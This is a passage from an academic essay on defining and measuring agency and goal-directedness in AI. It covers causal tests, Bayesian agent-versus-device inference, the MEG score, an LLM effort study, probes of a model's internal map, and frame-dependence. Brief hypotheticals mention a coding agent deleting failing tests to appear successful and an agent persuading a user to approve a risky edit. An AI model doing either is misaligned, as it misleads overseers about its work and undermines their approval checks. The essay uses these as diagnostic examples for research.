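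Both results show that the mouse adapts, but they don't show whether it cares about the cheese or about the right-hand square. The experimenters can test this by changing the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that changes one part of a system at a time and returns a diagram of the decisions and the goals they serve.

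The proof that the diagram is correct assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenters can alter each part of the system at will. These are demanding assumptions, and real people don't meet the first. Mr Jones may water the new grass for a month out of habit, but that wouldn't show that he never cared about the old grass.

Many machines also fail the test. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner fails because it doesn't adapt, although the thermostat and its designers together would pass. Kenton and colleagues say that most programs that learn by trial and error fail too, because developers usually freeze what the program has learned before putting it to use. A coding agent's language model is also frozen, but the agent can still adapt during a task because new information reaches the model through its prompt.

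A system can pass to different degrees. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast it adapts, how well its new behaviour works, how many kinds of change it can handle, and whether it can take on new goals. A person who feels cold adapts within minutes by putting on a coat, whereas a species may take thousands of years to evolve thicker fur.

### Agent or device?

The causal test needs someone who can interfere with the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use only a record of what the system did. They compare two kinds of explanation:

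- A **device** follows a rule that connects inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right".
- An **agent** chooses whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes.

Anything can in principle be described either way, so the question is which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

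> P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is its average over all the device rules. Averaging penalises explanations that need a lot of detail. If a thousand goals are equally likely beforehand, each starts with a thousandth of the weight, even one that fits the behaviour perfectly.

A falling stone is poorly described as an agent because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path, while Newton's laws predict it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that responds to each position without searching ahead. The network is strictly a device, but fully describing it as one would mean listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal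 are about equally simple.

To try the method out, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted to the square in front of them and to their own last move, which allows about 10^14 different fixed rules. Converted into odds, their results were roughly these:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
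|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The wanderer still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, so it was unlikely to get there by accident. The system that changes its mind counts as an agent only because the researchers used a model in which agents occasionally switch goals. With a fixed goal, the device explanation fits much better. Neither explanation fits random movement well, so the odds between them mean little in that case.

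These odds are extreme partly because the world is so small. With only four goals and one family of simple devices to consider, the method has few ways to go wrong. A larger set of either could change the answer, which is why Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. They also note that if every possible computer program counted as a device, some devices would simulate an agent. The agent explanation's advantage over the device explanation could then never exceed a limit set by the length of the simulator's description.

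Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The method also works poorly when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because such a simple policy has no shorter description. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

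### Scoring a goal in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does, and call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

For a system with policy π, the formula is

> MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D \| what the system observes) − log(1/\|D\|) ) ]

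D is a decision, and \|D\| is its number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The policies π* are models of how something pursuing the goal might behave, and the formula uses whichever one best predicts what the system does.

These models are the difficult part. A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so MacDermott and colleagues include a model for every achievable level of success. At each level, they choose the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still does that well, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except its success. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to

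> exp(β × expected utility of the option)

Utility measures how well an outcome serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the system chooses options with higher utility. When β is zero, the system chooses at random, and when β is infinite, it always takes the best option.

Suppose a system has two options and picks the one that serves the goal in 90 of 100 trials. Let that option have a utility of 1 and the other a utility of −1. The model that fits best has β = ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives the better option a probability of exactly 0.9. A uniform guess gives each option 0.5. The advantage of the goal model, with logarithms to base 2 so that the answer is in bits, is

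> 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits per choice

out of a possible 1 bit. Over all 100 trials, this adds up to 53 bits, so the record is about 10^16 times as probable under the goal model as under random choice. (This slightly flatters the goal model, because we chose β after seeing the record.)

Other success rates give these scores:

| Goal-serving choices out of 100 | Bits per choice |
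|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80 per cent case with a mouse looking for cheese, and get a score of 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. The system in the last row gets a positive score because avoiding the cheese 90 per cent of the time is no more random than finding it 90 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give systems that avoid the cheese a negative score.

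MEG gives a rock a score of zero, because the maximum score for a decision is the logarithm of the number of options, and a rock has only one. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test the definition with a "cheese-craving stone" and with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They concede that the proof may already cover the stone. It also covers the empty maze, but they object that a score of zero there doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, though no record of the mouse's movements in that maze could show that it has no interest in cheese either.

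A system scores low when its goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues measured systems that played perfectly in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the target from one square to four. The scores fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. When a computer searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the systems were all heading for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this better.

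The measure has important limits. It requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The score depends on which variables one measures, and any fully predictable system gets a perfect score for the goal of doing whatever it does. The score can also change greatly with circumstances. Two systems that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different scores.

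These tests can give different results for the same thermostat. If it always chooses correctly between on and off, MEG gives it one bit per decision toward its set temperature, the maximum for a system with two options. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, and it fails the causal test. These results are compatible because MEG measures how well the goal predicts behaviour in the present environment, while the causal test shows whether the goal would still predict behaviour in a different one. Users of a coding agent usually need to know the latter, because software projects keep changing.

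### Can't or won't

When a system fails to reach a goal, MEG doesn't show whether it lacked the ability or had the ability and didn't use it. For example, a weak chess player who badly wants to win and a strong one who is bored could get the same score.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" in a narrower sense, for how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it is given. Their formula is

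> GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did everything it could, even if it did badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

One test uses a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10 per cent, so a careful builder averages several readings. With four blocks to choose from, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but averages only 16.2. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

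To find the result with full use of abilities, Everitt and colleagues first tested each part of the task separately. For the tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it believed were tallest. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
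- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the two towers and build them, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were small enough that they could be due to chance. Several models got full scores on cognitive effort.

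The clearest evidence was that every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

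Long prompts can make language models perform worse, which might have explained these results. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what it was capable of.

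The eight models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a fairly stable trait, at least across small block puzzles. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced all eight.

The method estimates a model's ability from its performance on the separate parts, but the model could perform below its ability there too. The method would then underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. Better models won't remove this weakness. A low score is also ambiguous. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be serving those aims, much as a person might stop because she is tired.

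Everitt and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether a model that scores 0.67 makes less effort than an engineer would. Experimenters could collect human scores by giving people the blocks task with an unreliable ruler. Psychologists already use related tests. In some, each further reward takes more work than the last. In others, people try to make words from scrambled letters, some of which have no solution, and researchers record how long they keep trying.

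### Looking inside

In a follow-up study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids to reach a target square. The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

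Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. They suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Checking only whether the model reached the target would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

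Arghal and colleagues also trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It located the model and its target roughly but was poor at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this reconstructed map had been accurate, which suggests that many of its failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the target.

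The figure needs some caution because even a wrong map would make some bad moves look good, since at least one of the four directions is usually right on any map. Overall, the real grid accounted for about 87 per cent of the model's moves and the reconstructed one for 82.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to forcing the blurred map to give one location each for the model and the target. The match improved when they allowed several, but allowing several also makes a match easier. They also did not establish that the model uses the map, because altering its internal activity at one layer did not change its behaviour.

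Such work responds to the general complaint that behavioural tests ignore how a system thinks. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects a goal-directed system to have self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Several of these are features of cognition, and two systems might behave alike while only one plans. Kenton and colleagues answer that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind. They argue that their test is still needed to tell whether a system is trying to influence something or does so by accident.

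Another reply is that behaviour reveals more about cognition than it seems to, if the circumstances vary enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues that a system which adapts well to a wide range of changes must have learned a model of causes and effects. A system that had only memorised one good response would fail when conditions changed.

Knowing a system's goal and past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and predicts exactly how well each works for its current patients. Its known goal is to get the best outcomes for patients. Hospitals then plan to use it on people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has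 done so far. In one, the first treatment would help 20 per cent of the new patients and the second would help 80 per cent. In the other, the first would help 80 per cent and the second 40 per cent. Past behaviour cannot show which model the AI has, so observers cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove when observers can still rule out some choices, which is easier if the new conditions were common in the old data.

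Goals are also hard to infer because real agents have bounded rationality, meaning limited time and brainpower. An observer who assumes perfect play would conclude that a chess beginner who loses her queen wanted to lose it. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes with an error rate, and MacDermott and colleagues with β, but both treat mistakes largely as noise. A beginner's mistakes have causes, such as looking only one move ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models the plan as well as the goal. The agent forms a plan with limited resources, acts on it and revises it as it goes, so an observer can recognise what someone is attempting even when the plan is bad. But if a model of mistakes is loose enough to excuse any action, an observer can use it to attribute any goal to any system, even a rock.

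Researchers who look inside a system must still decide what counts as a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a policy's internal workings along with the intentional stance. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that the paper's classifiers learn to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback, on the assumption that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. If that assumption is wrong, the classifiers detect something other than goal-directedness.

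Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Their best argument is that the same behavior can fit goals described in different levels of detail. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within the hour, and the same match can fit all three. Dennett could accept much of this, since fit was always his criterion. But experiments can distinguish between goals that fit the same past behavior. A coding agent that has been making tests pass might be aiming for a working program or only for passing tests. To find out, one can give it a bug that is hard to fix and permission to edit the tests. If it deletes the failing test, it was not aiming for a working program. Many other goals would still be possible, including some that nobody has thought of.

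## Does agency depend on how the system and its surroundings are described?

Before testing a system for goals, someone must decide what the system is, what counts as its output and how long to watch it. The choice of system can change the result. For example, in Kenton and colleagues' causal test, a thermostat fails on its own but passes together with its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a reference frame, which is the set of choices an observer makes before judging.

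### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues take their definition of agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues and split it into four conditions. They argue that checking any of the four requires first making a choice that the system does not determine.

The first condition is individuality, which requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. One example, borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person holding a stick. If she is using it to feel her way through a dark room, the stick works like a longer arm, but if she is examining it, it is one more object in the room. Software allows even more boundaries. A program that learns by trial and error may contain a neural network and a random number generator. The boundary can enclose both, or only the last few layers of the network, with everything else counted as environment. The agent's best strategy can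 depend on which boundary is chosen.

Second, the system must be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system meets the condition depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. The wall is a weak example of this, because a model without the wrecking ball leaves out the cause of the collapse and so isn't a reasonable alternative.

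The third condition is having a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C fits the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. Mathematically, a goal that gives zero reward to every outcome fits any system, because all behaviour serves it equally well. Ruling out such goals requires an extra principle that the behaviour itself doesn't supply, such as Dennett's test of whether the goal improves predictions.

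The last condition is adaptation. A chess program that always gives the same reply to the same position adapts by one standard, because its moves depend on its opponent's, but not by another, because its rule for choosing moves never changes.

Since agency requires all four conditions, changing one choice can change whether a system counts as an agent. Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work.

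### One coding agent in two frames

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. In a narrow frame, the system is the language model alone, during a single request. In a wide frame, it is the model with its tools, its saved notes and the company that runs it, over several months. Applying the four conditions gives these verdicts:

| Condition | Model alone, one request | Model, tools, memory and company, over months |
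|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Yes: a file of numbers, with text going in and out | Yes, though the edges are blurred by contractors and rented servers |
| Source of action | Of the text, but not of the repair | Yes |
| Goal | Doubtful | Yes, and more than one |
| Adaptation | Only in that different prompts get different replies | Yes |

The model alone can only produce text, so the edit comes from within the system only if the system includes the tools. If the system also includes the company, the decision to start can come from within it too, for instance when an employee schedules the agent to run every night.

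Whether the model appears to have a goal depends on how much of its activity the description includes. A single request ends before any test result comes back, so nobody can see whether the model would have tried something else after a failure. A series of edits that continues until the tests pass is much better evidence of a goal. Including the company in the description also adds the company's own goals, such as keeping customers, which the user may not share.

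Whether an AI agent counts as adapting depends on whether the description of the system includes its memory and retraining. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but a saved note that the usual test command no longer works will change what the agent does next week. The company can also retrain the model. Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent even where the program it produces is not an agent on its own.

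Given the same prompt, the model is equally likely to write a correct repair in either frame. A developer choosing between two models for the same harness therefore needs the narrow frame, while a customer wondering what might happen to her files needs a wider one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses a still wider frame, describing an "agentic system" through the interaction of people, AI agents and their environment. This helps in studying how the three affect one another, but if the system includes all of them, nothing is left outside it to act on.

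The same problem arises for people, since a software engineer's brain could not repair a program by itself either. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* holds that a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intended actions. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason to treat a model without tools differently. One possible reason is that the brain's intentions are its own while the model's are not, but that reason concerns the model's intentions rather than its lack of tools.

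### Levels of abstraction

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) made a similar argument two decades earlier. It defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a stated meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light, which can be red, amber or green. A level containing only this observable leaves out the light's brightness and height. Wine can be correctly described by its maker, vintage and price, which matter to a buyer, or by its sweetness and acidity, which matter to a taster.

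They also imagine an observer watching chess who sees only which column each piece is in. A rook moving along its own column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer sees only the rows. The game looks almost random to both, and neither would be likely to guess that the players were trying to win, even though their two records together give the position of every piece.

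Floridi and Sanders apply this to agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Their broad definition, the one that fails to separate a man from an earthquake, belongs to a very abstract level. At a more detailed level, they ask for three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus. (This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word.)
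- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a system has each property depends on what one observes. A rock seen from ten metres away for ten seconds isn't interactive, but over a day it absorbs and releases heat, and over centuries it erodes.

Floridi and Sanders hold that whether a learning program is adaptive, and so an agent, depends on the level at which it is described. They consider it adaptive to someone who sees only its behaviour, but not to someone who reads the code and sees a program following rules.

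In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a machine that learned noughts and crosses. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held coloured beads for the possible moves, and the operator drew one at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removed a bead for each move the machine had made, and after a win, added several. A single game shows no learning, but over a long series the machine loses less and less. By Floridi and Sanders's reasoning, it stops being adaptive for anyone who knows the bead rule and can count the beads.

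This is hard to accept because the machine's later moves depend on how its earlier games went, whether or not anyone looks inside the boxes. If understanding how a system learns were enough to show that it doesn't adapt, a complete neuroscience would show that people don't adapt either. The two observers mostly disagree about the word "rule", which can mean either the changing odds of each move or the fixed procedure for updating those odds.

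The choice of level matters in practice because users usually see a program's behaviour and designers see its code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels to show differences between people and computers. It also examines whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

### Relative is not the same as arbitrary

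Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame "arbitrary". Their argument supports this fairly well if "arbitrary" means only that the system doesn't determine the choices. It doesn't show that all the choices are equally good, and they also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that if agency depends on the frame, it belongs to the observer's perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system.

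Velocity shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a passenger walks at 5 km/h toward the front of a train that is travelling at 100 km/h. Her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is her "real" velocity, but neither is a matter of opinion, because anyone who chooses the train as the frame and measures correctly will get 5. Observers can also convert one figure into the other:

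> velocity relative to track = velocity relative to train + velocity of train

They agree about much else too, such as that she takes 18 seconds to reach a door 25 metres ahead of her.

Once someone has fixed the boundary, the goal and the standard of adaptation, it is a matter of fact whether a coding agent changes its edits when the tests change, just as an object's velocity is a matter of fact once the frame of reference is fixed. But unlike with velocity, there is no general formula for converting a verdict about the model alone into a verdict about the model and its company. The comparison is therefore a reply to the charge that agency is subjective, but it is not evidence that agency is as well understood as velocity.

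Two proposals try to avoid relying on the observer's choice of frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* sorts systems into three classes: those with no memory, those with memory but fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Only systems in the third class can have agency. The classification still depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A language model with fixed weights seems to belong in the second class, while the model together with a company that retrains it belongs in the third. Thermostats are also hard to classify. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control.

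The other proposal, in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), is that an agent determines its own boundary. A living cell arguably does this by building and repairing its membrane, which is a good reason to think that some biological boundaries don't depend on the observer. The proposal is less helpful for a coding agent, because people assembled its parts and can rearrange them.

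Some frames are simply mistaken. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common type of learning program that has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. The critic's only aim is an accurate prediction, and the actor's only aim is a high rating, so neither part aims at the reward itself. They consider three descriptions:

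1. The actor and the critic are two agents with different goals.
2. The whole program is one agent that pursues reward.
3. The critic is the only agent, and the actor is part of the machinery.

The first two are accurate, though the second has less detail. The third looks reasonable but falsely implies that the program isn't trying to influence the reward.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain why the second description is legitimate even though neither part has the goal it mentions. They accept a simple model of a group as one agent if it faithfully represents the causes and effects in the detailed model. In particular, it should correctly predict what happens when someone changes part of the system. Attributing the goal that gives every outcome the same reward to a system makes no false predictions, but it makes no informative ones.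 They therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if it would follow different policies in at least two circumstances, which excludes rocks.

One frame is therefore better than another if it correctly predicts the effects of more of the changes that matter to the question, without detail that the question doesn't need. A record of every transistor might perfectly predict what a coding agent will do, but it would be useless to someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a customer database. Floridi and Sanders likewise deny that all levels of abstraction are equally good. They would rank levels by how well they explain and predict, how fully they use the data and how well they fit with other levels.

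Sometimes more than one frame will meet the criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can count as one agent under one definition of rationality but not under another. People with different purposes, like the developer and the customer, also need different frames.

### Is agency a social relation?

Timaite and Castelle (2025) make a more radical objection in *Agents Without Agency*. They argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, rather than a property of an individual system under any description. This status depends on who can hold whom to account. On this view, the common claim that AI systems have "increasing agency" is nonsensical.

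The evidence comes from anthropology and sociology. In some languages, including Samoan, grammar can offer clues about whom speakers regard as an agent, because "the boy" is marked differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In an experiment with ChatGPT, some participants came to see it as an agent and others did not. California has both granted and revoked permits for self-driving cars. Revoking a permit changes what a car may do without changing its software.

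Timaite and Castelle use a scheme from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into two parts:

- **Flexibility** is the ability to control one's behaviour, to design it to accomplish something, and to anticipate how others will react.
- **Accountability** covers how others evaluate the behaviour, and what the agent has a right or a duty to do.

They apply the scheme to six definitions from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any form of accountability, namely obligation. They conclude that a concept of agency without accountability is incoherent.

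The best reply uses their own scheme. A system's flexibility doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. If every user stopped regarding a coding agent as an agent but kept using it the same way, it would repair just as many programs. Flexibility also comes in degrees. One program may be able to change only a single file, while another may be able to change a whole project. If "agency" means the capacity to act toward goals, it makes sense to say that AI systems have more of it than they used to.

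Agency can be a relation and still increase. Debt is a social relation that exists only where people recognise obligations to repay, yet a debt can grow from £100 to £200. If California allowed self-driving cars onto more roads, the cars would have more agency in Timaite and Castelle's own sense.

People can also attribute agency wrongly. In 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing automaton known as the Turk, and many spectators believed that the machine was playing, but a human player was hiding inside. If being treated as an agent were enough to be one, the spectators would have been right until someone exposed the trick. Timaite and Castelle could answer that only the hidden player was truly answerable for the moves, but then the spectators' beliefs don't determine who the agent was.

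The objection is still right that some actions exist only because other people recognise them. Anyone can type out a purchase order, but it commits a company only if the company has authorised the sender. A coding agent with permission to release software can do things that an equally skilled agent without it can't, so an account of what a system can do has to include its permissions.

Timaite and Castelle are also right to warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by blaming its AI system. Measuring the system's abilities more accurately would not prevent this, because a high score doesn't show who should be held responsible for damage the system causes.

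### What a comparison has to state

The choices Abel and colleagues describe involve activities, kinds of action and other actors, but their list of the parts of a frame includes none of these.

The activity determines which goals are relevant and which changes a system should adapt to. A chess program should respond to an unusual opening, but failing to notice a fire alarm doesn't count against it. The boundary drawn around a system affects which actions are available to it. For example, an engineer can copy a chess program's moves only if her boundary includes a phone. Where the boundary is drawn therefore partly determines whether anyone could list the available actions in advance.

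The boundary also determines who counts as another actor. Suppose a user has to approve each edit a coding agent makes. If the agent talks her into approving a risky edit, that counts as influence over another actor only if she is outside the system.

The time horizon also matters. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes it among the choices that define an agent, and treats its claims as comparative only when those choices match. For example, a coding agent that is faster than an engineer over an hour may fall behind over a year if it keeps no notes.

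The claim that the agent is better at repairing software than the engineer can therefore be checked only if the conditions are specified. For example, the claim could be that the agent repaired more programs when both were given the same twenty faulty programs, the same computer and one working day, with web access but no help from other people. The result might be different if the engineer could phone the people who wrote the programs.

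## In which activities does a system have agency?

A trial on twenty faulty programs measures agency in only one activity, repairing software. The system that does best may be unable to do anything else, like a champion chess program that can't play draughts.

People rarely need to name the activity when they say that another person has agency, because someone with one ability usually has many others. A person who can restore a payment service can almost certainly also read a map and boil an egg. We can't assume the same of a machine, so a claim that it has agency needs to name the activity.

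How broadly to define an activity is also a choice. "Programming" covers both correcting a date function and designing a bank's payment system, and an agent that can do the first may be far from able to do the second.

### Breadth, depth and duration

Breadth is the number of activities in which a system can reach goals. Depth is how hard a goal it can reach within one activity, and duration is how long it can keep working toward a single goal. The chess program has great depth in a single activity, while an ordinary adult has much more breadth but only modest depth in most activities.

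Duration needs a careful definition, because otherwise a thermostat that runs from October to March would count as doing a longer task than nearly any person does. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could take one each. The parts of a long task depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a new fault. By this rule, the thermostat does thousands of very short tasks over the winter, because a new thermostat could take over every hour without any record of what the others had done.

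Researchers differ on whether breadth is part of agency. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make generality one of four properties that constitute agency in AI, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. They profile AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on all four. Chai and Railton list seven basic dimensions, including planning and learning, but none of them is the number of activities a system can perform. Their examples of agents with low profiles on these dimensions are a sponge larva, which can swim toward light and settle on a reef but can't plan, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room by wandering through it.

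If generality is part of agency, AlphaGo would gain agency by learning to book trains, even if its Go stayed the same. That is reasonable as a description of the whole system, but the added agency would make no difference to its Go opponents. We can avoid this problem by naming the activity in which a system has agency and treating the system's breadth as a separate fact.

A general learning method can also produce specialist programs. AlphaZero's method produced champion play at both chess and Go, but each trained program plays only its own game. A coding agent is itself a generalist, because its language model has learned from writing about almost everything and its basic tools, such as files, commands and web pages, are as useful for accounts and travel bookings as for code. The activities it can handle are therefore mostly things that people do at a desk.

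### Who chooses the list?

To compare the breadth of two systems, someone has to draw up a list of activities. Suppose an AI system completes 90 per cent of software tasks and 5 per cent of household tasks, while a person completes 40 per cent and 95 per cent. (The figures are invented.) Their overall scores depend on the mixture:

| Tasks on the list | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 8 software, 2 household | 73% | 51% |
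| 5 software, 5 household | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 software, 8 household | 22% | 84% |

The AI system wins if software makes up more than about 64 per cent of the list. Each competitor's ability is the same in every row.

Instead of choosing tasks by hand, researchers can sample them from the work people do, weighting each occupation by the hours spent on it. This makes sense for a government that wants to know how many jobs might change. But if only paid hours count, bathing one's own child gets no weight, and if the weights follow wages, an hour of a surgeon's work counts as much as many hours of a cleaner's. A list based on human occupations also leaves out activities that people can't do, such as examining millions of chess positions a second.

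METR had a version of this problem with its own tests, which cover skills used in research and software engineering. After enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, METR (2026) concluded that it was important to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. Near-duplicate tasks are another difficulty, because an agent that can do one can often do the rest. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and METR's analysis reduces the influence of large families by weighting each family by the square root of its number of tasks, so nine similar tasks count about as much as three unrelated ones.

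### When a new tool adds agency

Whether a new tool increases a system's agency also depends on the activity. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on designing AI agents for regulated settings such as public offices, defines agency as what a system can perceive and affect, which depends on its tools and the information it can reach. Safin and Balta add that agency is relative to the task, so a new tool or data source increases agency only if it lets the system accomplish more in that task.

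Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that returns the wrong month, and can already read files, edit them and run tests. A second text editor would add nothing to its agency in this task, and neither would access to the company's payroll system, although most people would call that a powerful permission. Online access to an outside library's documentation would add agency if the fault lay in how the function uses that library. If the task were to pay the staff, the agent would gain agency from access to the payroll system but not from the documentation.

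Safin and Balta also propose five levels of agency, each of which usually includes the ones below it:

1. reasoning about text that the user supplies
2. using safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields
3. reading outside sources, such as a case-law database
4. making outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as creating a draft record
5. making outside changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting a final filing or a payment

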